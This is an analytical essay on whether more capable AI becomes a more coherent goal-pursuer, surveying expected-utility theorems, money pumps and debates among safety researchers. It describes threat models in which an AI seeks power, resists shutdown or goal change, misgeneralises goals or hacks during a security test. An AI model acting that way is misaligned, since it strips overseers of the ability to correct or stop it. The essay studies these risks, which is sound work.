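# Do more capable minds become more coherent agents or less stable ones?

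## What coherence means and where the case for AI risk relies on it

A mind is coherent to the extent that its beliefs, preferences and actions fit together. Many arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic depend on the assumption that a more capable system will also be more coherent, meaning that it will settle on a goal and pursue it consistently. Critics doubt this link between capability and coherence. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory, for example, is the hypothesis that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

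A good deal of practical safety work depends on who is right, since an AI that steadily pursues the wrong goal calls for different defences from one that fails erratically. To separate the two, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrow a pair of terms from statistics. Bias is the part of a system's error that recurs on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes from attempt to attempt. (Error-incoherence is their name for variance's share of the total.)

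Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly 40 times in 100. The first spreads its 60 wrong answers evenly, 20 to each wrong option, while the second gives the same wrong option all 60 times. Asked only once, they are equally unreliable. But if each is asked many times and its most common answer is kept, the first model is almost always right and the second is almost always wrong. Hägele and colleagues found a similar difference when they averaged repeated answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to a set of difficult science questions. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, but bias did not change. They add that averaging is often impractical for an AI acting in the world, because it usually cannot reset the situation and try again.

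The two kinds of failure also differ in what happens when people try to stop them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts the passive damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown with the damage from a capable agent whose objectives conflict with ours. An agent with the wrong goal might resist being stopped, whereas nuclear contamination is only hard to clean up. The useful defences against such an agent are getting the goal right in training, detecting a wrong one, and keeping the ability to switch the system off. Erratic failure looks more like an industrial safety problem, which calls for redundancy and for checks before anything irreversible.

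There are already small-scale cases of AI agents consistently pursuing the wrong goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that learned in training to open chests with keys, but also acquired the goal of collecting keys. In an environment full of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) distinguishes it from other failures because the model stays competent instead of acting randomly.

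### The risk argument in steps

The argument for catastrophe has many versions, but most of them share a skeleton:

1. AI systems become very capable, eventually far more so than people.
2. Such a system pursues some goal effectively, over long periods and around obstacles. *(This step assumes coherence.)*
3. The goal differs from ours.
4. Seizing power and resources serves most goals, so the system seeks them at human expense.

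If all four hold, people end up competing for control with something better at the competition than they are.

Each claim appears in *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. For step 1, they point to the game of Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. For step 2, they argue that companies want systems that finish long tasks and, as a deeper reason in their view, that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. For step 3, they argue that present training methods shape what a system does without reliably determining what goals it has. Step 4 covers more than money and computing power, because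 people who try to shut a system down or change its goal are obstacles to the goal it is already pursuing.

Hägele and colleagues single out the assumption in step 2. The scenario requires a system that has the wrong objective and remains a coherent optimiser over a long horizon. Developers have to train a language model both to optimise and to aim at what people intend, and nobody knows which of these properties will prove more robust. The scenario people worry about occurs if the model loses the intended aim while it can still optimise coherently, whereas a model that loses the ability to optimise first would behave erratically.

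In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists three reasons that defenders of step 2 give for believing it. Goal-directed systems are valuable, economically and otherwise. Training may produce them even when nobody intends it. And "coherence arguments" may imply that a system with some goal-directedness will acquire more over time. Only the third reason draws on the mathematics of rational choice, so a flaw in the mathematics would not affect the other two.

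Coherence also enters, less visibly, at step 4. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals from the claim that agents will in fact pursue power. Writers on the subject tend to conflate the two, and the inference from the first to the second often rests on modelling AI systems as optimisers of goals. Thorstad objects on different grounds. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if certain to get away with it, out of concern for other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Someone who cares about both money and fairness can weigh them consistently and still decide against the robbery. So even a perfectly coherent AI would be dangerous only if it gave human interests too little weight, which is the subject of step 3.

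### Capability, goals and expected utility

Capability here means the range and difficulty of the problems a mind can solve. The definition deliberately leaves out goals. Carlsmith similarly uses "intelligence" for abilities such as planning, learning and remembering, and sets aside broader readings such as "achieving objectives". On the broader reading, a system that pursued nothing consistently could hardly count as intelligent. Step 2 would then almost follow from step 1 by definition, and no experiment could provide evidence against it.

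Goal-directedness means reliably acting to bring about certain outcomes, over time and as circumstances change. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays to win whatever its opponent does, but drops any plan as soon as a better one is available. Stockfish can only play chess, so a system can evidently be highly goal-directed with very little general capability.

The property also comes in degrees. Grace imagines a series that starts with a thermostat, then one that intelligently controls the windows, and ends with a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees.

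Near the far end of such a series stands the expected utility maximiser, an agent whose choices always favour the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. The recipe, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lays it out, is to give every possible outcome a value, give every outcome a probability for each available action, and take the action with the best average. In symbols, an option that leads to outcome *o*₁ with probability *p*₁, to *o*₂ with probability *p*₂ and so on has the expected utility

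EU = *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + …

where *u* is the value scale.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows where the values come from, using the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Cardiff is set at 1 and Amsterdam at 0. Bangkok's value depends on which gamble between the other two cities the traveller considers exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is worth 3/4. To maximise expected utility, the traveller must then choose a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of Cardiff, which has an expected utility of 0.8, over Bangkok, but choose Bangkok over a gamble with a 70 per cent chance.

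No physical system fully meets this standard, because the calculation is intractable, so Grace calls real goal-seekers, including humans, "pseudo-agents". Some versions of the risk argument don't need a maximiser. Carlsmith requires only "agentic planning", which means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The Go program AlphaGo qualifies, but a thermostat or a randomly twitching robot doesn't. Carlsmith explicitly doesn't assume that such a planner maximises expected utility, or even that its objectives stay constant across circumstances. Even with these weaker assumptions, Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent in 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

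### The four axioms

The idea that a rational agent must look like a maximiser owes much to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and it rests on four axioms:

1. **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
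2. **Transitivity.** If the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
3. **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. **Independence.** If the agent likes B at least as much as A, this stays true after someone mixes the same chance of some third thing into both.

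Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility scale on which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any two such scales differ only in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Each of the axioms can be disputed, and completeness matters most to the argument about AI. Continuity can also seem odd, because it implies that anyone who prefers ten dollars to nothing would accept some small chance of death to get it. Many people deny that they would, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

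Many people violate Independence in a famous example that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. Someone will draw one of 100 tickets. Option one pays $2,400 on every ticket. Option two pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on another 66, and nothing on the last. Many people choose option one. If the 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, option one pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and option two pays $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose option two. In each version the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so by Independence they should not affect the choice, and no utility scale fits both choices.

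### A money pump

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that breaks one can be exploited by a money pump. This is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to move from any option to one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C for A plus a dollar, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C, and A for B, each for another dollar, and the agent accepts both times. The agent now has A again and is three dollars poorer. Since it still prefers C to A, the trader can repeat the cycle.

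Preferences like these can be understandable. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic chooses among a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers each post to the one a rank below, because the loss of prestige outweighs the extra $500, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the loss of prestige. A dean who charges $20 a swap can take $60 from the academic in three swaps that end at the original post.

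An obvious way to avoid the loss is to look ahead. An agent that knows all three offers are coming can see that it would accept the last one, so trading C for B would leave it holding A and three dollars poorer. It therefore stops at C, having paid one dollar for something it prefers to A, and nobody has exploited it.

Gustafsson repairs the argument by putting the payment first. Suppose the agent holds A and knows it will get up to three offers, with no more after it accepts one. The first is to pay a dollar and keep A, the second is to swap A for B for free, and the third is to swap A for C for free. Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. The second offer is then a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus a dollar and B, so the agent pays if it prefers A to B by more than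 a dollar. Its foresight leads it to pay for A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

This money pump works only against cyclic preferences. The other axioms need separate arguments. Gustafsson finds compelling arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only a nearly compelling one for continuity.

### Five meanings of "coherence"

Being safe from a money pump is a long way from relentlessly pursuing a goal, and people call both "coherence". The word covers at least five properties:

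1. Preferences without cycles or reversals, or preference coherence. A researcher can test for it by offering many pairs of options and checking whether the choices fit a single ranking.
2. Pursuit of one goal over time. The natural test is to put obstacles and distractions in the way and see whether the agent returns to what it was doing.
3. The same result on repeated attempts at the same task. Hägele and colleagues measured this, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question.
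4. The same behaviour across wordings and tasks. A model that gives one verdict on a dilemma and the opposite verdict on a paraphrase lacks it, even if it repeats each verdict perfectly.
5. In people, emotional and psychiatric stability, which enters the debate through the old idea that great intelligence and madness go together.

The risk argument depends on an AI pursuing one goal over time, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences. A mind can have some of the properties on the list without the others, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about another.

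A person in a manic episode might sleep three hours a night and, for weeks, put every waking hour and all the family's savings into one business plan. This person is psychiatrically very unstable, but may be pursuing a single goal more consistently than at any other time in their life. Increased goal-directed activity is one of the symptoms psychiatrists use to diagnose mania.

A machine can also be consistent without pursuing a goal. A calculator with a faulty chip, for example, may give the same wrong sum at every attempt. Its error is then all bias and no variance, which Hägele and colleagues treat as the mark of consistently pursuing the wrong objective.

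## The case that capability pushes minds towards coherence

The definition of capability leaves out goals, so people who expect capable AI to be coherent have to explain what would make it coherent. They have proposed several mechanisms, from self-repair to market pressure, and these support different kinds of coherence.

### Self-repair

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), AI researcher Steve Omohundro concluded that systems able to rewrite their own software would converge on the kind of rational agent described in von Neumann's work. *The basic AI drives* (2008) makes a similar claim about sufficiently advanced AI of any design. It uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

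Omohundro set out the reasoning in a March 2008 conference talk, published online as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He considered a robot built to win at chess. Changing its code to make it learn faster would help in every later game, so it has a strong reason to modify itself. But a change that subtly altered its goal would also affect everything it did afterwards, which could be a disaster by its present standards. The robot therefore has reason to study itself carefully and clarify its goals. If it also cares about draughts, it needs a way to weigh the two games against each other, which a utility function provides.

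A system that doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser can waste resources even when nobody is running a money pump. In Omohundro's example, someone with cyclic preferences among three cities would spend time and energy driving in circles. Rivals can make the losses worse, since businesses and competing species profit from exploiting each other's irrationalities. But rivals put pressure only on the weaknesses they are already exploiting, while a system that examines its own design can look for all the others too. Omohundro said it would have an incentive to remove every one "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

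Omohundro's talk defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to succeed. The argument therefore explains why a goal-seeker would become more consistent, but not why a capable system would seek goals in the first place. It also assumes that the system can understand and edit itself. Omohundro didn't think programmers could easily prevent self-modification. If they gave a system a revulsion against changing its own code, for example, it might build another system to run the improved version.

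### Waste and consistent prices

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, tries to show where the utility function comes from. He starts from the idea of a dominated strategy, which is one that some alternative strictly beats by the agent's own standards.

Take a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose the administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. Swapping the two would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spend. Once the administrator has made every swap of this kind, the remaining choices fit a single price per life, with everything cheaper accepted and everything dearer refused. The administrator needn't have any such price in mind, and may find the very idea offensive.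 (The result is only approximate when some options are large compared with the budget.)

The reasoning extends to agents that care about several things. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and one orange. However much she likes oranges, she would have been three apples better off without trading.

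Yudkowsky treats probabilities in the same way. If Alice gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails, she will swap an apple for a bet that pays 0.8 apples on either result, because

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04.

She is then certain to lose a fifth of an apple.

Even the preferences in Allais's example can cost an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether it gets nothing or one of the first two options, and a switch, initially set to the sure million, determines which one. Before the toss, the current setting gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and the other gives it a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so it pays a penny to move the switch. If it wins the toss,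 it prefers the sure million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back. An agent that foresaw this could leave the switch alone and keep both pennies.

Yudkowsky describes these demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and cites results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the rigorous version. It is disputed whether any theorem proves what Yudkowsky needs, and Thornley (2023) denies it in *There are no coherence theorems*. The demonstrations also depend on the agent already caring about something, such as lives or fruit, but they don't limit what it can care about.

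Perfect coherence is also usually impossible to compute in a complicated situation. Yudkowsky replies that an AI much cleverer than us could still look coherent to us, because we wouldn't be able to spot its mistakes. A weak chess player, for example, can't predict where Stockfish will go wrong, and does best to assume that it won't. This coherence is relative to the observer, and the AI might still have inconsistencies that would show up in unfamiliar conditions.

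### Coherence as a pressure

Even if incoherence is wasteful, an AI may never get rid of it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had also pointed out that any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function, so coherence alone doesn't logically require goal-directedness. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the point about logic and argues that coherence still changes which behaviours are likely. With the clarifications that Grace added in a discussion with Shah, the argument runs roughly as follows:

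1. A system has goals at least weakly, in that it sometimes takes outcomes into account when it decides what to do.
2. If its preferences are inconsistent, it will sometimes give up things it values for nothing.
3. The system and its makers can therefore gain by removing the inconsistencies, and more consistent rivals have an advantage over it.
4. Removing them will usually leave the system wanting much the same things as before, with less conflict among them.
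5. A system that no longer works against itself has more effect on the world in the directions it favours, which makes it more goal-directed.

For step 2, Grace imagines an assistant bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the original $5 membership. If the bot wants its owner to have a gym membership, a better one if possible, and more money, but weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, then it has a reason to change by its own standards. This is true even though an observer could invent a utility function that makes the sequence ideal.

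This reply to Shah depends on a distinction between what a system does and what it prefers internally. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off.

Steps 4 and 5 are guesses about what usually happens. For step 4, if a creature treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, Grace expects it to settle on a figure such as twelve. It's much less likely to develop an unrelated passion, such as riding dolphins. For step 5, a company that rotates three chief executives with different priorities will spend much of its effort undoing its own work, even if none of them means to thwart the others.

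In the discussion with Grace, Shah agreed that the argument makes sense for systems that already weakly have goals, but thought the step from "intelligent" to "weakly has goals" was weaker. Neither claimed to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Two weeks later, in a follow-up page for AI Impacts, Grace listed what must hold for a system to reform itself. It has to be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be a logical relation among a very large number of preferences, and the likely loss has to be big enough to deserve attention. It also has to be able to alter its own preferences and to treat the loss as a reason to do so. The last condition may fail because an agent that pays to trade in a circle approved of every trade, and might conclude that losing the money was good. Grace added that the pressure may be so weak "as to be often irrelevant".

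Responding to the pressure also takes effort, and a full overhaul of preferences may not be the easiest way to do it. A commenter on Grace's post suggested that a creature might install a quick fix against the trap it keeps falling into. For instance, a rule against buying back anything it has just sold would prevent many losses without changing the preferences behind them, and most of the pressure would end once the losses stopped.

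People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still make the inconsistent choices of the Allais paradox. Grace takes this as evidence that the pressure towards coherence isn't overwhelming, but is wary of applying it to AI. Computers have quickly done things that took evolution a very long time, and how hard it is for a mind to reform itself depends on the tools it has. Inconsistency may also have helped people, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

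Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had a more basic objection. In a comment on the post, Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make no progress. Ngo didn't deny that weakly goal-directed agents have reason to become expected utility maximisers, but doubted that anyone knew what this meant for a real agent. Grace's examples of waste still stand, but the objection makes it unclear whether reducing waste brings an agent closer to expected utility maximisation or just makes it better at particular things.

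### What developers and customers select

Even if an AI doesn't notice its own inconsistencies, someone else may have a reason to remove them. Imagine an AI that pays up to $15 for a red ball on Tuesdays and up to $10 on other days. Its preferences are consistent if it cares what day it is. But an owner who would never pay more than $12 will want to change them. In this case, the owner pushes the AI towards whatever suits the owner, which may or may not make it more coherent.

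Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online companion that what developers want will push AI strongly towards goal-directedness. In the companion's *Resources for Chapter 3*, they say an AI "wants" something if it is goal-directed in roughly the sense used here, whether or not it has feelings.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the same companion, considers a series of medical problems. Perhaps an AI with good intuitions about drugs could cure Alzheimer's disease without much persistence. Cancer seems more likely to require a deep understanding of human biology, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that a cure for ageing would surely need an AI that keeps going when it hits an obstacle, works out what it needs to learn and designs its own experiments. Companies will keep pushing for AI that can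 solve such problems, which will make it more driven. The companion's early example is OpenAI's o1 model, which behaved this way in a computer security exercise although it had been trained to solve general puzzles, not to hack.

The argument's main precedent is human evolution. People who actively pursued a hot meal or a sharper axe left more descendants than people who didn't. But natural selection gave people many separate desires rather than a single overriding desire for descendants, and they kept pursuing those desires after they had invented birth control. The precedent therefore supports persistence better than preference coherence, since a mind can persistently pursue each of many desires and still be inconsistent overall.

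The argument also assumes that persistence on paid work will carry over to situations where nobody asked for it. Customers have as much reason to want an AI that stops when told to as one that finishes a long job. If training can reward both, the market will favour systems that pursue a goal only as long as someone wants them to.

### What planning requires

Persistence might also be part of solving hard problems, regardless of who is paying for the work. *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the companion, illustrates this with the digger wasp. A wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it outside while she inspects the burrow, then pulls it in. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported repeating this forty times. In a different colony, a wasp took the cricket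 straight in after two or three repetitions.

A driver who has memorised a list of turns is like the first wasp, while one who has learned the street map can work out new routes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that selection favours the more flexible kind of mind, which predicts the consequences of its actions and searches for plans that achieve its goals. They add that even a little planning must help, because if it were useless below the human level, mice would have kept spider-sized brains and saved the energy.

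For AI, the argument rests on how hard it is to plan everything in advance. Suppose a biologist expects to run 20 experiments, each with two possible results and each chosen based on the results so far. A complete plan would have more than a million branches. It's far easier to keep the goal in mind and choose one experiment at a time. Soares, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, concludes that succeeding at long tasks and behaving as if one wants something are more or less the same thing. When Soares wrote this, AI did little of either, but AI agents have since become much better at long tasks.

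Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the debate under Soares's post that a system good at working out which action would best achieve X may be just as good at doing so for Y. It may adapt to obstacles as Soares describes, but anyone can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Christiano argued that the case for AI risk depends on people being unable to do this, and he accused Soares's side of moving between two meanings of "want". Commenters who agreed added that one could ask the system again after every setback, and that corporations often seem to achieve long-run goals even though the parts doing the work don't have them.

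Another participant replied on Soares's behalf that whether an AI has a goal depends on where one draws its boundary. A program might repeatedly ask a language model for the next step towards a goal and then carry it out. The whole program then has a goal, even if the model inside it has none of its own. As tasks become harder, developers also have a reason to let the program overcome more obstacles without asking. A defender of Soares added that an AI could succeed at the task its trainers set while wanting something else.

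Christiano's objection still limits the planning argument, which gives good reason to expect a model to stay coherent during a task, but not to keep the same goal when it gets a different request tomorrow. A goal would last across tasks only if training put it into the model or its memory.

### From many values to a few

A system could become more coherent by acquiring many small values in training and later merging them. Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes such a process without relying on expected utility. An agent learns to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as scientists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who once valued honesty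 for its own sake may then start lying whenever it seems useful.

The agent has to trade simplicity against preserving the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism. Both have counterparts in machine learning. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions that generalise, which favours merging values, but training changes a network gradually, which favours keeping existing ones. An AI might also reason explicitly about how to reconcile its goals, and training could then build its conclusions into the model.

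Ngo worries about what the broad values would be. An AI that has learned to be curious, to seek access to more tools and to stockpile resources might come to see all of these as ways of gaining power over the world. One that has learned human morality and cooperation with other AIs might instead become benevolent towards other agents. The two could behave much the same before the change, so the outcome would be hard to predict.

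A critic in the discussion of Ngo's post asked why a mind that values X, Y and Z for their own sake would come to care about some W that summarises them, since it has nothing to gain by doing so. Ngo answered that narrow values often fail to settle what to do. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley and wrong to push someone in front of it, but also believe that acting with a lever is morally no different from acting by hand. Ngo expects highly capable minds to notice when their thinking doesn't make sense and to correct it.

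But a different commenter pointed out that they could also correct it by adding an exception when two rules conflict, and that as people become expert at chess, their rules become more detailed and have more exceptions. An agent that did this might have perfectly consistent preferences but no broad goal.

Ngo also gives reasons why AI might systematise less than people. Even people mostly systematise their moral values, and rarely feel any need to systematise their taste in food. Artificial networks have more capacity than brains, so they have less need for simplicity. Further training can even make values narrower. If an AI has learned to acquire resources in general, and its developers then train it where money is the only resource, it may end up caring only about money. Ngo accepts that the whole idea is very speculative.

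### Self-repair in 2025

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay made expected utility central to the case for coherence. The companion to the 2025 book bases its case for expecting goal-directed AI on what hard tasks require and what training does, without relying on a coherence theorem. This version is less exact, because "wanting" comes in degrees and the argument gives no way to tell how much of it a given task requires.

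*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* presents a looser version of the self-repair argument. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the AI systems of 2025 understood their own inner workings no better than people understand their neurons, and couldn't remake themselves at will. They expect this to change, and think an AI would then fix whatever it regarded as a flaw, judging by its preferences at the time.

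In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that an AI which keeps modifying itself will probably reach a "reflective equilibrium", where its core preferences hardly change any more. They expect the process to be complicated. An agent in decision theory revises its estimates of what its actions will achieve, but never its utility function. People, however, can come to value a means for its own sake. Someone who drives to the same shop a hundred times for groceries may grow fond of the drive and miss it after moving away. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to have complications of its own. It might, for instance, start out with something like curiosity, decide that it could calculate the value of new information directly, and delete the impulse.

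## The case that coherence theorems prove much less

Critics of the coherence arguments mostly accept the mathematics but dispute what people infer from it. Two of their objections are easy to confuse. Rohin Shah argues that a system can maximise expected utility without having any goals, while the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that a system can have goals and avoid every pointless loss without maximising expected utility.

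### A robot that only twitches

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, describes a robot that constantly twitches. Someone could build it by connecting a random number generator to some motors. It isn't trying to twitch as much as possible, so it wouldn't gather spare parts or resist a person who came to switch it off. But it does maximise a utility function. Let *h* stand for everything that has happened so far and *a* for an action, and define

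*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot would do *a* after *h*, and 0 if it wouldn't.

The robot scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would score less. The same construction works for every possible agent, including one that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". (An author of an earlier paper that used the construction suggested a repair. If an agent's life can end early, it might gain points by departing from its script in order to survive, so its score has to stay at 0 after the first departure.)

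The construction works because the utility function covers whole histories. Omohundro's driver, who circles among three cities, wastes energy if they care only about which city they are in. But a driver might prefer the history with all the driving to every other history. Since no history happens twice, no sequence of choices can prove such a driver inconsistent.

Limiting utility functions to snapshots of the world would rule out this excuse. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences are limited in that way, and snapshots leave out things people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise.

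Shah argues that the common warning that a maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic applies only to some mistakes. A function that mistakenly assigns a 1 to a history where Shah stubs a toe is slightly wrong but does almost no harm. The warning makes sense for mistakes about something broad, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality, but a utility function with that sort of mistake already describes a goal.

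In a later comment, Shah asked readers to imagine a universe without chance, where an AI can predict everything perfectly. An AI with the wrong goal would be just as dangerous there as here, but the axioms about lotteries would be irrelevant. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would then imply only that an AI which picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C, and it's hard to see how anyone could derive a catastrophe from that.

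Shah agrees that nobody would build a highly intelligent machine that only twitches, but this is a fact about the people who build AI and doesn't follow from the theorem. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and wants the case for risk to rest on the reasons to expect this.

### Replies from prediction, complexity and training

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed a connection between goal-directedness and expected utility. He calls a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected utility maximiser. Asking which moves would win predicts a chess program better than working through its code by hand. For the twitching robot, a one-line program that prints "it twitches again" predicts just as well as a model of the whole world combined with Shah's utility function, and is far shorter. Shah's function is also useless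 for prediction, because writing it down requires already knowing what the robot will do.

Shah replied that many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This objection works against a definition based on what a particular observer finds convenient, but less well against Fernandez's other version, which is based on the shortest program that predicts the system. The answer then depends only slightly on the choice of programming language, and not on how much the observer knows about laptops.

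Fernandez defined goal-directedness but only stated an expectation that most systems smarter than us would meet the definition. Another commenter doubted that the definition would help much in practice. To find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximiser, someone has to work out how it would behave, and they could then check directly whether it would deceive us.

The researcher who had suggested the repair also raised an objection based on complexity. Suppose a machine receives one yes-or-no signal at a time. After 300 signals it could have any of 2³⁰⁰ histories, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If its responses to these histories followed no pattern, specifying its behaviour would require a table with an entry for every history. No physical machine could hold that table, so real systems must follow more compact rules.

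This eliminates nearly all of the behaviours that Shah's construction covers, but not the twitching robot, which, as Shah pointed out, is easy to build. A compact rule needn't be a goal, so the reply also needs a reason to think that compact rules for solving hard problems involve goals. The argument from what planning requires provides one, but it doesn't use the theorem.

A more recent commenter argued that training would supply what Shah says is missing. Developers usually grade an AI on results, and a strategy that runs in circles gets worse results, so training would remove an "infinite preference" for histories full of circular trades. Another participant replied that the first step is to show that the AI cares about outcomes, and the second is to ask what such an agent would do if it were very competent. Training on results is a good reason to accept the first step, and this participant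 strongly expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But that is a prediction about training, and no theorem guarantees it.

Shah's objection therefore holds as a point about logic. A reviewer of the essay suggested that Yudkowsky had meant only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must maximise expected utility. Thornley's objection applies even to this weaker claim.

### What the theorems assume

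Many papers and posts on AI risk contain some version of the claim that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected utility maximiser. In 2023 Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found that none establishes this claim.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms. It doesn't show what happens to an agent that violates one. Leonard Savage's theorem derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from preferences that meet a longer list of conditions, but it doesn't show that an agent that violates those conditions will suffer losses either.

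The Complete Class Theorem, which Yudkowsky cited, comes closest to linking expected utility maximisation to avoiding waste. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. Under the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a chance above zero. But the proof starts from an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

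Arguments about betting, like the one about Alice and her coin, also involve guaranteed losses. But they constrain only an agent's beliefs, and Alice could correct her probabilities without changing any of her preferences.

An agent that has to choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences. In Thornley's example, someone can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, because they still couldn't rank the two. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

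### The money pump for incomplete preferences

Call the egg with a dollar A+, the egg alone A, and the album B. The agent prefers A+ to A, but has a gap between B and each of the others. It starts with A+. A trader offers B in exchange, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg but not the dollar, although it could have kept both.

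Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Giving up A+ counts as turning it down, so the agent now refuses A, which is worse than A+, and keeps the album. It is no worse off by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

The rule never forces such an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent passes up A+ in order to choose between X and Y. Because it can foresee that choice, it does this only if at least one of them isn't worse than A+. If X is worse than A+, then Y isn't, and the rule forbids X. The agent can't prefer X to Y, because it would then prefer A+ to X and X to Y, which would make Y worse than A+ too.

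The proof requires the agent's strict preferences to be transitive. The agent must also know in advance which trades it will face, predict its own later choices, and remember its past ones. It needs the memory because an agent that gave up A+ for the album must refuse the plain egg, while one that found the album in the attic may accept it. Thornley argues that if an agent loses out because it didn't know what was coming, the fault lies in its knowledge, not its preferences.

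### Attempts at a counterexample

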